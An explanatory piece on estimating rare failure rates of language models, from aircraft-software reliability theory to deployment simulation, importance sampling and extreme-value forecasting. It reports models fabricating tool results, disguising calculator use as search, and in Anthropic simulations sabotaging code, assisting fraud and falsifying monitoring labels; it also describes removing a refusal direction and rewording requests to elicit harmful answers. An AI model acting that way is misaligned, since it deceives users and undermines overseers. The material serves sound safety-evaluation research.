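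### What older research on software assumed

Engineers who certify aircraft software have faced this problem too. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight-control program that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, one copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

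Their calculation assumes that the probability of failure is the same for every input, and that testers learn only whether each output was right. It also assumes that a test runs no faster than real use and that testers can afford few copies, rarely more than ten. The last two assumptions matter a great deal. Butler and Finelli give the expected test time as

test time = R · K · t / P

where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour of real use, t is the length of the flight in hours, and P is the permitted probability of failure. With ten inputs a second and a tenth of a second to test each one, the answer is 1.14 million years. If the system received only one input a month and testing an input still took a tenth of a second, the answer would be 16 days. Butler and Finelli set such slow systems aside because they were writing about real-time control.

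A chatbot is closer to the slow system. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, and a company that answers 2.5 billion messages a day could generate 7.5 billion test replies with the computing power it normally uses in three days. The obstacle is then the cost of generating and grading the replies rather than the time needed. For an agent that works on one task for a day, time again becomes part of the obstacle.

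Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test without failures. If the observer started with no idea of the failure rate, and the software has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

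The chance of running for another period as long as the test without a failure is therefore 50%. The formula also applies to messages instead of hours. After a million test messages without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the first failure will come within the next million. ChatGPT's users send that many messages in about 35 seconds.

An observer who starts with other evidence can be more confident, but the test itself adds little. In a simple version of their model, the observer initially thinks the first failure is as likely to come before time b as after it. A test of length t₀ with no failures moves that midpoint to b + t₀, so each hour of testing adds only one hour to it. For a 1,000-hour test to bring the midpoint to a million hours, the observer must have started with a midpoint of 999,000 hours.

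Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence, such as the developer's record, that could justify such a strong starting belief. If a development method has produced n sufficiently reliable products in n attempts, and the observer knows nothing else, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92%, which leaves far too much doubt for a safety-critical system. Even this figure assumes the new product resembles the old ones.

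Another candidate is redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and the system fails only if two versions fail together. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about three times in 100 million hours. But as Butler and Finelli point out, a year of testing without a joint failure shows only that joint failures are rarer than roughly once a year, so it can't confirm the independence the calculation assumes. In an experiment Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. An AI developer who multiplies a model's failure rate by the rate at which a monitor misses failures also assumes independence.

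Fixing the failures that a test finds doesn't solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command-and-control system whose programmers corrected each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The most frequent faults show up first, so each later fix takes longer to find and improves the program less. A fix can also introduce a worse fault, and gaining confidence that it hasn't requires another long run of the program. If a developer retrains a model after a failure, earlier clean trials are weak evidence about the new model unless one assumes that the retraining did no damage.

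In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and wrote that its basic message was still valid, but that they had never meant to set a fixed numerical limit. Cheaper computing had made much longer simulated tests feasible. With longer tests, more of the doubt is about whether the simulated environment is realistic and whether the program that judges the outputs is correct.

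### Checking the results as they arrive

With tests this large, testers want to stop early if a model is clearly bad and to continue if the result is unclear. A fixed-size test doesn't allow this, because each extension gives a bad model another chance to pass.

One solution, described by Butler and Finelli, is to fix the number of failures instead of the number of trials and judge the system by how long those failures take to occur. If the tester stops at the first failure and accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a good system, a system that fails at ten times the acceptable rate will still pass more than half the time. Waiting for three failures reduces that chance to 1% or 2%, but a very safe model may never fail three times.

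A more flexible solution is a sequential test that stays valid however often the tester looks. Take the claim that a model fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. The tester keeps a score, which starts at 1. After each trial, the tester multiplies the score by the probability of that result if the failure rate were 1 in 100,000, divided by its probability if the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000:

- after a clean trial, the multiplier is 0.99999/0.9999, or about 1.00009
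- after a failure, it is 0.00001/0.0001, or 0.1

If the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the average multiplier is

0.9999 · (0.99999/0.9999) + 0.0001 · 0.1 = 1

The score then behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake. If the model fails more often than 1 in 10,000, the game is worse than fair and the chance is lower. The tester can therefore check the score after every trial and accept the claim with 95% confidence as soon as the score reaches 20.

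This freedom costs some extra trials.

| Failures seen | Trials needed, size fixed in advance | Trials needed, checking after every trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 33,300 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 58,900 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 84,500 |

To refute the claim, the tester can keep a second score that compares a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with 1 in 10,000. Each failure multiplies this score by 10, and each clean trial reduces it by about 0.09%. Two failures in the first 1,700 trials raise it above 20, so a bad model can fail the test quickly.

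Sequential testing saves few trials when a model rarely fails, because the rule of three still applies. Under any stopping rule, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes at least about 30,000 trials, even if none of them fails.

### Replaying real conversations

All these calculations assume that the test contexts come from the population in the claim. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI tries to achieve this for ChatGPT. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

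1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying information, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Have a grading model label each reply for known kinds of misbehavior. The share of replies with each label is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

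Real conversations also contain few clues that a test is under way. The last step lets the company find out how wrong its forecasts were, which few safety tests allow.

Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of behavior. Eleven covered harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the rest covered deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

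The population includes only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business accounts, API traffic, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The simulation also covers only one reply at a time, although the team found no meaningful improvement when it tried simulating several.

### Three registered hypotheses

Before looking at what GPT-5.4 did after release, the team publicly registered three hypotheses:

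- **H1:** the forecasts are more accurate than assuming that every rate stays where it was for the previous model.
- **H2:** the forecasts are more accurate than ones derived from "challenging prompts", a test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave.
- **H3:** no new kind of misaligned behavior occurs in about 0.003% of replies or more.

The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made its main forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but not entirely before the release. After looking, it found and corrected two errors in the figures for the rival forecasts, and both corrections made its own method look worse.

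The table shows how the forecasts did at each stage. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favorable if the simulation had no real advantage, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05.

| Forecasts | H1, against the previous rate | H2, against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | Better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
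| April 20, after the update | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The results never supported H1. The final p-value for H2 is just below 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say it doesn't count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The only forecasts made before the release did not clearly beat either rival.

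H1 was a hard test because many rates barely changed between the two models, which made "no change" an excellent forecast. The simulation came closer than that forecast in three of the nine categories whose rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and in eight of the 11 that changed more. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, although nobody can tell before release which categories will have them.

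The scoring rule also gave common behaviors more weight. The simulation lost the most on fabricated facts, where it forecast 127 cases per 100,000 replies. The previous rate was 268 and the actual rate was 322. The simulation gained nearly as much on lying about tools, where it forecast 198, compared with a previous rate of 65 and an actual rate of 207.

For H3, the team's audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehavior. The threshold θ comes from the same binomial arithmetic as the rule of three, with two changes. The team assumed that the audit would notice a new behavior only if it appeared at least ten times, and it applied a Bonferroni correction for up to ten new kinds:

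P[Binomial(n, θ) < 10] = 0.05/10

With n = 700,000, θ is 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. A behavior that common would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If the audit could reliably detect a behavior from a single case, and only one new kind of behavior were possible, the limit would be 3/n, or about 0.0004%.

Even the higher limit holds only if the audit never misses a behavior with ten or more cases. The only evidence for this is a retrospective run, which showed that the audit would have found one fairly common behavior in GPT-5.1 before its release. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behavior just below the threshold could occur about 71,000 times a day.

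### How good were the forecasts?

For release decisions, it may be enough to know whether a behavior will become more or less common. Across the three releases after GPT-5, 13 of the harmful-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while challenging prompts correctly predicted 7.

Three of the six misses for challenging prompts were about extremist content. The challenging prompts had drawn no extremist replies from any model, so that test predicted no change each time. Without those three cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 out of 10, a much less striking difference. But a test that finds no failures in any model can't rank the models, and the simulation got all three cases right.

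OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast is about 15 or 7. OpenAI also says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's volume, a behavior at that rate could still occur 12,500 times a day. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

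### Why a confidence interval would have missed the worst error

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", where the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so assuming no change would have been much more accurate.

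Sampling error can't explain a miss this large. If the forecast came from 200,000 replies, roughly the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, then 1.7 per 100,000 means about three cases. The 95% confidence interval for three cases runs from 0.3 to 4.4 per 100,000, and the real rate was eight times the top of that range. The interval accounts only for random variation in sampling from the simulated population, so replaying ten times as many conversations would have narrowed it without correcting the forecast.

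To find the cause, Williams and colleagues compared three rates for each behavior:

- **A:** GPT-5.4 replying to conversations that users had with GPT-5.2, which is the forecast
- **B:** GPT-5.4 replying, in the same simulation, to conversations that users had with GPT-5.4
- **C:** GPT-5.4 in real use

The total error then splits into two factors:

A/C = (A/B) · (B/C)

A and B use the same model and the same simulation, so A/B measures the effect of changes in what users ask. B and C use the same model and the same kind of conversation, so B/C measures how far the simulation differs from the real product. One ratio can be above 1 and the other below 1, in which case the two effects partly cancel.

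Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from B/C. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was generating the test replies with different software from what serves real users, and says it has since fixed this.

A developer can't calculate B before release, because nobody has talked to the new model yet. But the developer can replay the current model's conversations with the current model itself and compare the results with its real behavior. This would expose many faults in the simulation in advance, though it would miss any that affect only what the new model does differently.

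Changes in what users ask may be harder to remove. For the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Part of that variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions after release. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, but those conversations can't show what users will do with a tool that doesn't exist yet.

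### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying is harder when the model acts as an agent, because its next step may depend on files, websites and services that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model imitate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex.

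The simulation became much more realistic when the second model could see the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A third model acted as judge, trying to pick the real continuation of a task over a simulated one. It mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is about what guessing would give. The team had tuned the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might still tell the two apart.

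### A route for outside auditors

Only the developer has recent private conversations to replay. To see what an outsider could do, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to older ChatGPT models.

Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough to show roughly which failures are common, but not to certify a low rate. Even if a behavior never appears in 100,000 replies, the upper limit on its rate is 3 in 100,000, and that limit applies to WildChat's population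 instead of today's users.

Outside auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect deception. When the team hid the reasoning from the graders, the average error for the deceptive and other misaligned behaviors rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models, since its conversations came from ChatGPT. Nobody has yet shown that a public collection works for agents. Auditors also need the developer's help to check a forecast, because only the developer can measure the real rates after release.

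## Can failure rates too low to sample be estimated?

Direct sampling requires about 3 million trials without a failure to support an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate, because each trial shows only whether the model failed. Newer methods get more information from each trial by using the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words, the pattern among the riskiest prompts, or how close an ordinary answer came to being a failure. A few hundred samples can then yield an estimate below one in a billion. The estimate is credible only if the method's assumptions hold, and testers often can't check those assumptions from the samples.

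The methods also differ in what they treat as random. Some fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's answer is harmful, while others draw the prompts at random.

### Sampling from a less safe model

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. A tester who can read these probabilities can calculate how likely an answer is without waiting for the model to produce it.

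Angell and colleagues use this in a technique called importance sampling. They fix the prompt, build a less safe version of the model, collect answers from that version, and then correct for having sampled from the wrong model. Let P(x) be the probability that the tested model gives answer x, and U(x) the probability that the less safe version gives it. The estimate from k answers is

estimate = (1/k) · Σ h(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ)/U(xᵢ)

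where h is 1 if the grader calls the answer harmful and 0 if not.

Suppose the tested model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 times, and the less safe version gives it 20% of the time. In 1,000 samples from the less safe version, the answer appears about 200 times. Each appearance counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the total is about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. If the 1,000 samples came from the tested model instead, there would be about a 90% chance that none contained the answer.

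To build the less safe version, Angell and colleagues compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then remove part of it while the model writes. Removing more makes harmful answers more common but less like the original model's, which makes the estimate noisier. To keep the two versions close, the researchers can mix in the original model's probabilities at every token, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens.

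They tested this on five open models with the same 313 harmful requests they used to show how repeated sampling uncovers failures. For most requests, 1,000 answers from the less safe version gave about the same estimate as 10,000 direct samples. Overall, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

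This comparison left out every request for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, so it can't validate the method's lowest estimates. For one request, the method put the probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 at 5 in a trillion. Angell and colleagues then had another model write 25 rewordings of each request, with roughly the same meaning. The riskiest rewording of that request had an estimated probability of 1.5 in 1,000, which is 300 million times higher.

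The highest of 25 noisy estimates is high partly by chance, but direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. With 100 answers to each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their riskiest rewordings. A tiny failure rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely to other wordings of the same request.

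Importance sampling also does not correct for false alarms. In the example above, the less safe version refuses 80% of the time and the original 99.99% of the time, so an ordinary refusal has a weight of about 1.25. If the grader wrongly flags a single refusal among the 1,000 answers, the estimate rises by 0.00125, which is more than 12 times the true rate.

### Failures that the less safe version rarely shows

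Suppose the tested model has a second way to fail, which occurs 3 times in 10,000 and brings its true failure rate to 4 in 10,000. The less safe version fails this way only once in 100,000 times. In 1,000 samples from the less safe version, there is a 99% chance that the second failure never appears, and the estimate will then be about 1 in 10,000. In the remaining 1% of cases, it usually appears once, with a weight of 30, and the estimate jumps to about 3%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true rate, but almost all individual runs will give about a quarter of the true rate.

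*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. A common warning sign is a few samples with much larger weights than the rest. In the example, though, every harmful answer has the same weight until the second kind of failure appears, so the weights look stable even though the estimate is wrong.

A tester could protect against this by drawing half of the answers from the original model. Every kind of failure would then appear at least half as often as in direct sampling, and a long run without a new kind of failure would set a valid upper limit on what the less safe version had missed. That limit would be about 6/n for n answers in total, twice as high as with direct sampling. A tighter limit requires assuming that the less safe version fails in every way that the original does. This assumption is plausible when the failure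 is answering a request that the model should refuse, since the less safe version refuses less. It is harder to defend for sabotage, because a model might have reasons for sabotage unrelated to refusing.

Yang and colleagues have the most impressive results so far at very low probabilities. They train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original, instead of adjusting the model's internal activity. They therefore don't need any examples of the event to start. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. For the simplest events, which depended on whether certain tokens appeared, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling at probabilities below one in 10 million, even with training included.

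The estimates were still rough. When each estimate used 128 samples from GPT-2, a small language model, 95% of repeated estimates for events below one in 10 million were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. But the largest model tested had only about 2.6 billion parameters, and checking whether a token appears is much easier than checking whether an agent has sabotaged a project.

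### Random prompts and fixed answers

Importance sampling can also work on prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small models that always choose the most likely next token, so the prompt is the only source of randomness. They generated prompts by drawing each token independently from a fixed list, such as English words or fragments of Python code. They then estimated how often the model would output a particular token whose probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To establish the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts, in which the rarest targets would be expected to appear only about four times.

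Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for direct sampling to find most of these targets even once. Wu and Hilton got their best estimates from importance sampling. They searched for prompts that made the target token more likely, sampled more heavily around them, and reweighted the results. However, if the search finds no prompts that cause the failure, the estimate is zero.

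A model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit number, illustrates the problem. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen number. But the function's outputs behave as if they were random, so the probability that a random input produces that number is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Someone who understands how the model works can make this estimate without finding such an input.

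Their second approach tries to use that kind of understanding. It splits the model's final internal state for each prompt into two uncorrelated parts and assumes the parts are independent. Every first part can then be combined with every second part, so 65,536 prompts would give about 4.3 billion artificial states. The estimate is the share of those states that would produce the target. This approach did better than direct sampling but worse than importance sampling. Uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and the estimate may be inaccurate if they do. Wu and Hilton nevertheless consider the approach promising because it could work for failures that nobody can find.

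### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Engineers use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate how often a river will rise above its highest recorded level. Jones and colleagues apply it to prompts. They measure the probability q that each prompt in a small random sample leads to the harmful behavior, then use the highest values of q to forecast the highest value in a much larger sample.

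First they convert each q to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln q)

Let ψ(n) be the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory suggests that for many distributions, the highest scores lie close to a straight line:

ln(1/n) = a · ψ(n) + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend the line to larger n.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a q above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a q above 10⁻⁶. As n grew tenfold, the exponent shrank by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase, to 4.5 for one prompt in 10,000 and about 3.4 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts is therefore predicted to produce the harmful behavior about once in 2,400 attempts, although no prompt in the original sample of 1,000 came close to that rate.

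The main tests concerned dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest q among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all combinations of sample sizes and models, 72% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by far more than a factor of ten.

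The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time. An unbiased forecast would be too low about half the time, so the extreme-value method overestimates more often than it underestimates. But a developer who treated its forecast as an upper limit would still be wrong about a third of the time. The method gives an estimate without a confidence limit, and Jones and colleagues list measures of uncertainty as future work.

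Most of these forecasts also covered only the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which misses every other way of giving the same information. Jones and colleagues usually calculated this probability because measuring q by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation. They did use repeated sampling in a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, with at least 100 answers to each prompt. In that test, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether any prompt in the larger set would succeed more than half the time.

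They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n prompts once:

1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₙ)

The chance of getting at least one harmful answer can be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is an 86% chance that at least one will.

The method extrapolates by assuming that the line stays straight beyond the data. As with the Gaussian curves that some privacy auditors assume, a close fit in the middle is weak evidence about the far end. Suppose one prompt in 10 million contains a phrase that always makes the model misbehave, while the other prompts follow the line perfectly. The ten riskiest prompts in a sample of 1,000 would give no sign of that phrase. The tests covered extrapolation to samples at most 1,000 times the size of the original, whereas going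 from 1,000 prompts to ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages means extrapolating by a factor of 2.5 million.

The forecast also assumes that future prompts come from the same population as the sample. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may change their prompts in response to the model, which would break this assumption.

Angell and colleagues combined the two approaches by using importance sampling to measure q for any harmful answer, not just one sentence. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 rewordings to a test set and used it to predict the highest risks in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the task was fairly easy because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first, and the random split meant both could contain rewordings of the same request. Their method uses the observed values directly instead of fitting a line, so it can't predict a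 risk higher than any in the test set.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. It randomly splits the training tasks into a small set and a large one, and trains the agent so that an extreme-value forecast from the small set matches its riskiest behavior in the large one. If this works on new tasks, it would make the straight-line assumption safer. But the training can straighten the tail only for failures that the training tasks bring out.

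### Breaking a rare event into stages

Another way to estimate the probability of a rare event is to split it into stages and multiply the probabilities of passing each one. If 10% of answers are longer than 500 tokens, 10% of those are longer than 1,000, and 10% of those are longer than 2,000, then one answer in 1,000 is longer than 2,000 tokens. Each 10% is easy to measure if the tester can sample from the answers that passed the previous stage.

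Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this idea in a method called RareTrap. It treats the prompt as random and needs only the model's answers, so an outsider can use it on a commercial model. They looked at two faults that waste computing power, extremely long answers and extremely repetitive ones. For long answers, the method works like this:

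1. Generate 1,000 random prompts and record the length of each answer.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest answers. The shortest of these answers sets the first threshold.
3. Make small random changes to the 100 prompts to produce 900 new ones, rejecting any change that brings the answer below the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new set of 1,000 until enough answers reach the target length.

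If the target takes m stages and a share s of the last set reaches it, the estimated probability is

0.1^(m − 1) · s

The table shows the stages for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, with a target of 6,000 tokens.

| Stage | Length reached, in tokens | Share of the current set | Estimated share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 492 | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1,022 | 10% | 1 in 100 |
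| 3 | 2,243 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 23.3% | 2.3 in 10,000 |

This took 3,700 prompts. The same number of direct samples would have contained less than one such answer on average.

The figure of 2.3 in 10,000 is almost useless for estimating how often real users get 6,000-token answers, because the random prompts are nothing like real ones. To make a prompt, RareTrap draws 200 random numbers, converts them into 40 points in the space where a small language model represents its tokens, and picks the token nearest to each point, so the resulting string doesn't have to form a sentence. A safety filter blocked 73% of these prompts before Claude could answer them. Phi-4-reasoning wrote more than 20,000 tokens in response to every one of the first 200 prompts, which it doesn't do for ordinary users.

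Changing the small language model changes the prompts and therefore the estimate. For one Nvidia Nemotron model, the estimated probability of a 20,000-token answer was 54.5% with one source of prompts and 0.93% with another. Eshra and colleagues describe their figures as reference measures for comparing models under fixed conditions, not estimates of how often something happens in deployment. The artificial prompts are useful because changing the random numbers slightly gives a slightly different prompt. There is no equally simple way to move from one real conversation to another while tracking how common each is.

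Even for the artificial prompts, the result is an estimate rather than a bound. The estimate agreed with direct sampling in the four cases that Eshra and colleagues checked, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

The method also assumes that severe failures lie near milder ones. Length has a natural scale, and a prompt that leads to a 2,000-token answer may be a small change away from one that leads to 6,000. Yang and colleagues point out that many failures, such as an agent deleting important data, have no such scale. An agent that is about to delete a database may look exactly like one that isn't. Yang and colleagues also tested a related method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026). That method explores answers by making small changes to them, and it found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

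Splitting can also work within a single answer. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that fixes the prompt and has the model write many answers in parallel. At intervals, the method pauses the writing, groups the unfinished answers by how likely each seems to end in failure, and gives every group about the same number of copies. Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look risky. The method replaces them with 500 copies that share their total weight of 1%, so each copy counts as 0.00002. It also cuts the other 990 to 500, which share the remaining 99%. If 5 of the risky copies end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.00002, or 1 in 10,000.

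Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however badly the method groups the answers. All the text comes from the original model, so they don't need a less safe version. But bad grouping can again cause runs to miss failures. If a failure comes from an answer that looked harmless, each copy counts as almost 0.002, so most runs will miss the failure and a few will greatly overestimate its rate.

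### Lower bounds that cannot be too high

Nazeri and colleagues give up on estimating the failure rate and prove that it is at least a certain size. They fix the prompt and picture the model's possible answers as a tree, in which each branch is a token that could come next and has a known probability. If they could follow every branch to the end, they could add up the probabilities of all the harmful answers and get the exact failure rate. The tree is far too large for that, but any harmful answers they do find give a lower bound:

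p ≥ P(x₁) + P(x₂) + … + P(xⱼ)

where x₁ to xⱼ are different harmful answers. Suppose a search finds one harmful answer with a probability of 0.0001 and another with 0.00002. The failure rate is then at least 0.00012, whatever the rest of the tree contains. No sampling takes place, so the bound has no confidence level and bad luck can't make it too high.

The search follows fairly probable branches that produce activity inside the model similar to that of harmful answers. When the text so far is harmful, the search stops and counts the probability of the whole branch, assuming that nothing the model writes next can make the answer harmless. This assumption is true by definition if the grader looks for forbidden words, as in three of the four tests. A grader that judges the whole answer might change its verdict after reading the end, so the bound could be too high.

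The table compares this method with direct sampling when both can generate only 1,000 tokens. Raising a model's temperature setting makes it choose unlikely tokens more often. The ranges for direct sampling are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and request | Temperature | Lower bound from the tree | Range from direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, request A | 0.2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0 to 3.8% |
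| Llama 3.2 3B, request A | 1.0 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 to 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, request B | 0.4 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 to 10% |
| Phi-4, request C | 1.0 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 to 26.4% |

The ranges for direct sampling are wide because 1,000 tokens cover very few complete answers, only about 12 for Phi-4. The two columns still leave a large gap. For request A at a temperature of 1.0, the true failure rate could be anywhere between 4 in 10 million and about 5%. A longer search can only raise the lower bound, and the bound doesn't show how far below the true rate it is.

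Of these methods, this one is the closest to a privacy audit. Nazeri and colleagues can use any search, because a poor one only lowers the bound, just as a weak attack only lowers the measured privacy loss. Their bound of 1.3 in a million would refute a claim that Llama 3.2 3B, at a temperature of 0.4, gives a harmful answer to request B less than once in a million times. If the search had found nothing, the claim would be no more certain.

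Unbiased estimates can also refute claims. A quantity that is never negative exceeds 20 times its average at most 5% of the time (Markov's inequality). Dividing an unbiased estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. For example, an importance sampling estimate of 1 in 10,000 gives a lower limit of 5 in a million, even if the tester chose the less safe version badly, as long as they chose it before drawing the samples. *SCARCE* (2026), a method that learns its stages from data, uses a related inequality to limit how far its estimate can rise above the truth at any stage. No similar rule stops an estimate from falling far below the truth, as the example with two kinds of failure showed.

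A lower bound for one prompt is most useful against a claim about every prompt. Differential privacy is such a claim, so one canary can refute it. A claim about the average over a population is harder to refute with one prompt. If request B makes up one in a million messages, a failure rate of 1.3 in a million on it adds only about one in a trillion to the average. A tester could compute lower bounds for many randomly drawn prompts and average them, but that would reintroduce sampling error. Nazeri and colleagues leave the extension to populations of prompts for future work.

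In principle, the tree could also confirm a claim. Every harmless answer that the search finds reduces the probability left over for harmful ones, so

p ≤ 1 − (total probability of the harmless answers found)

This works for a model that can only reply "approve" or "reject", because the tester can read both probabilities directly. It quickly becomes impossible as answers get longer. To prove that the failure rate is below one in a million, the search would have to list harmless answers that together make up more than 99.9999% of the total probability. If an answer had 100 tokens, with just two equally likely choices for each, the search would have to check about 10³⁰ answers to a single prompt.

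## Can planted behaviors show what a safety audit misses?

A safety test's results don't show which failures it missed. Privacy auditors plant examples, called canaries, so they know what their attack should find. Safety testers have two counterparts to the canary, and they measure different things.

One option is to plant a tempting situation in the model's input, such as a file of passwords that an agent could read but doesn't need. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations of this general kind on frontier models from six developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its published case studies include models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels used to monitor AI. A tempting situation tests the model itself, and if testers draw the situations at random from a population, they can use the results to bound the failure rate in that population. Anthropic was deliberately looking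 for misbehavior, so its cases show that these failures can happen, but not how often they happen in ordinary use.

The other counterpart is a planted behavior. Researchers train an unsafe disposition into a copy of a model, then give the copy to auditors who don't know what the disposition is. (Researchers call such a copy a "model organism", by analogy with the mice and flies that biologists study.) Because the researchers know which behavior they planted, they can test whether the audit finds it.

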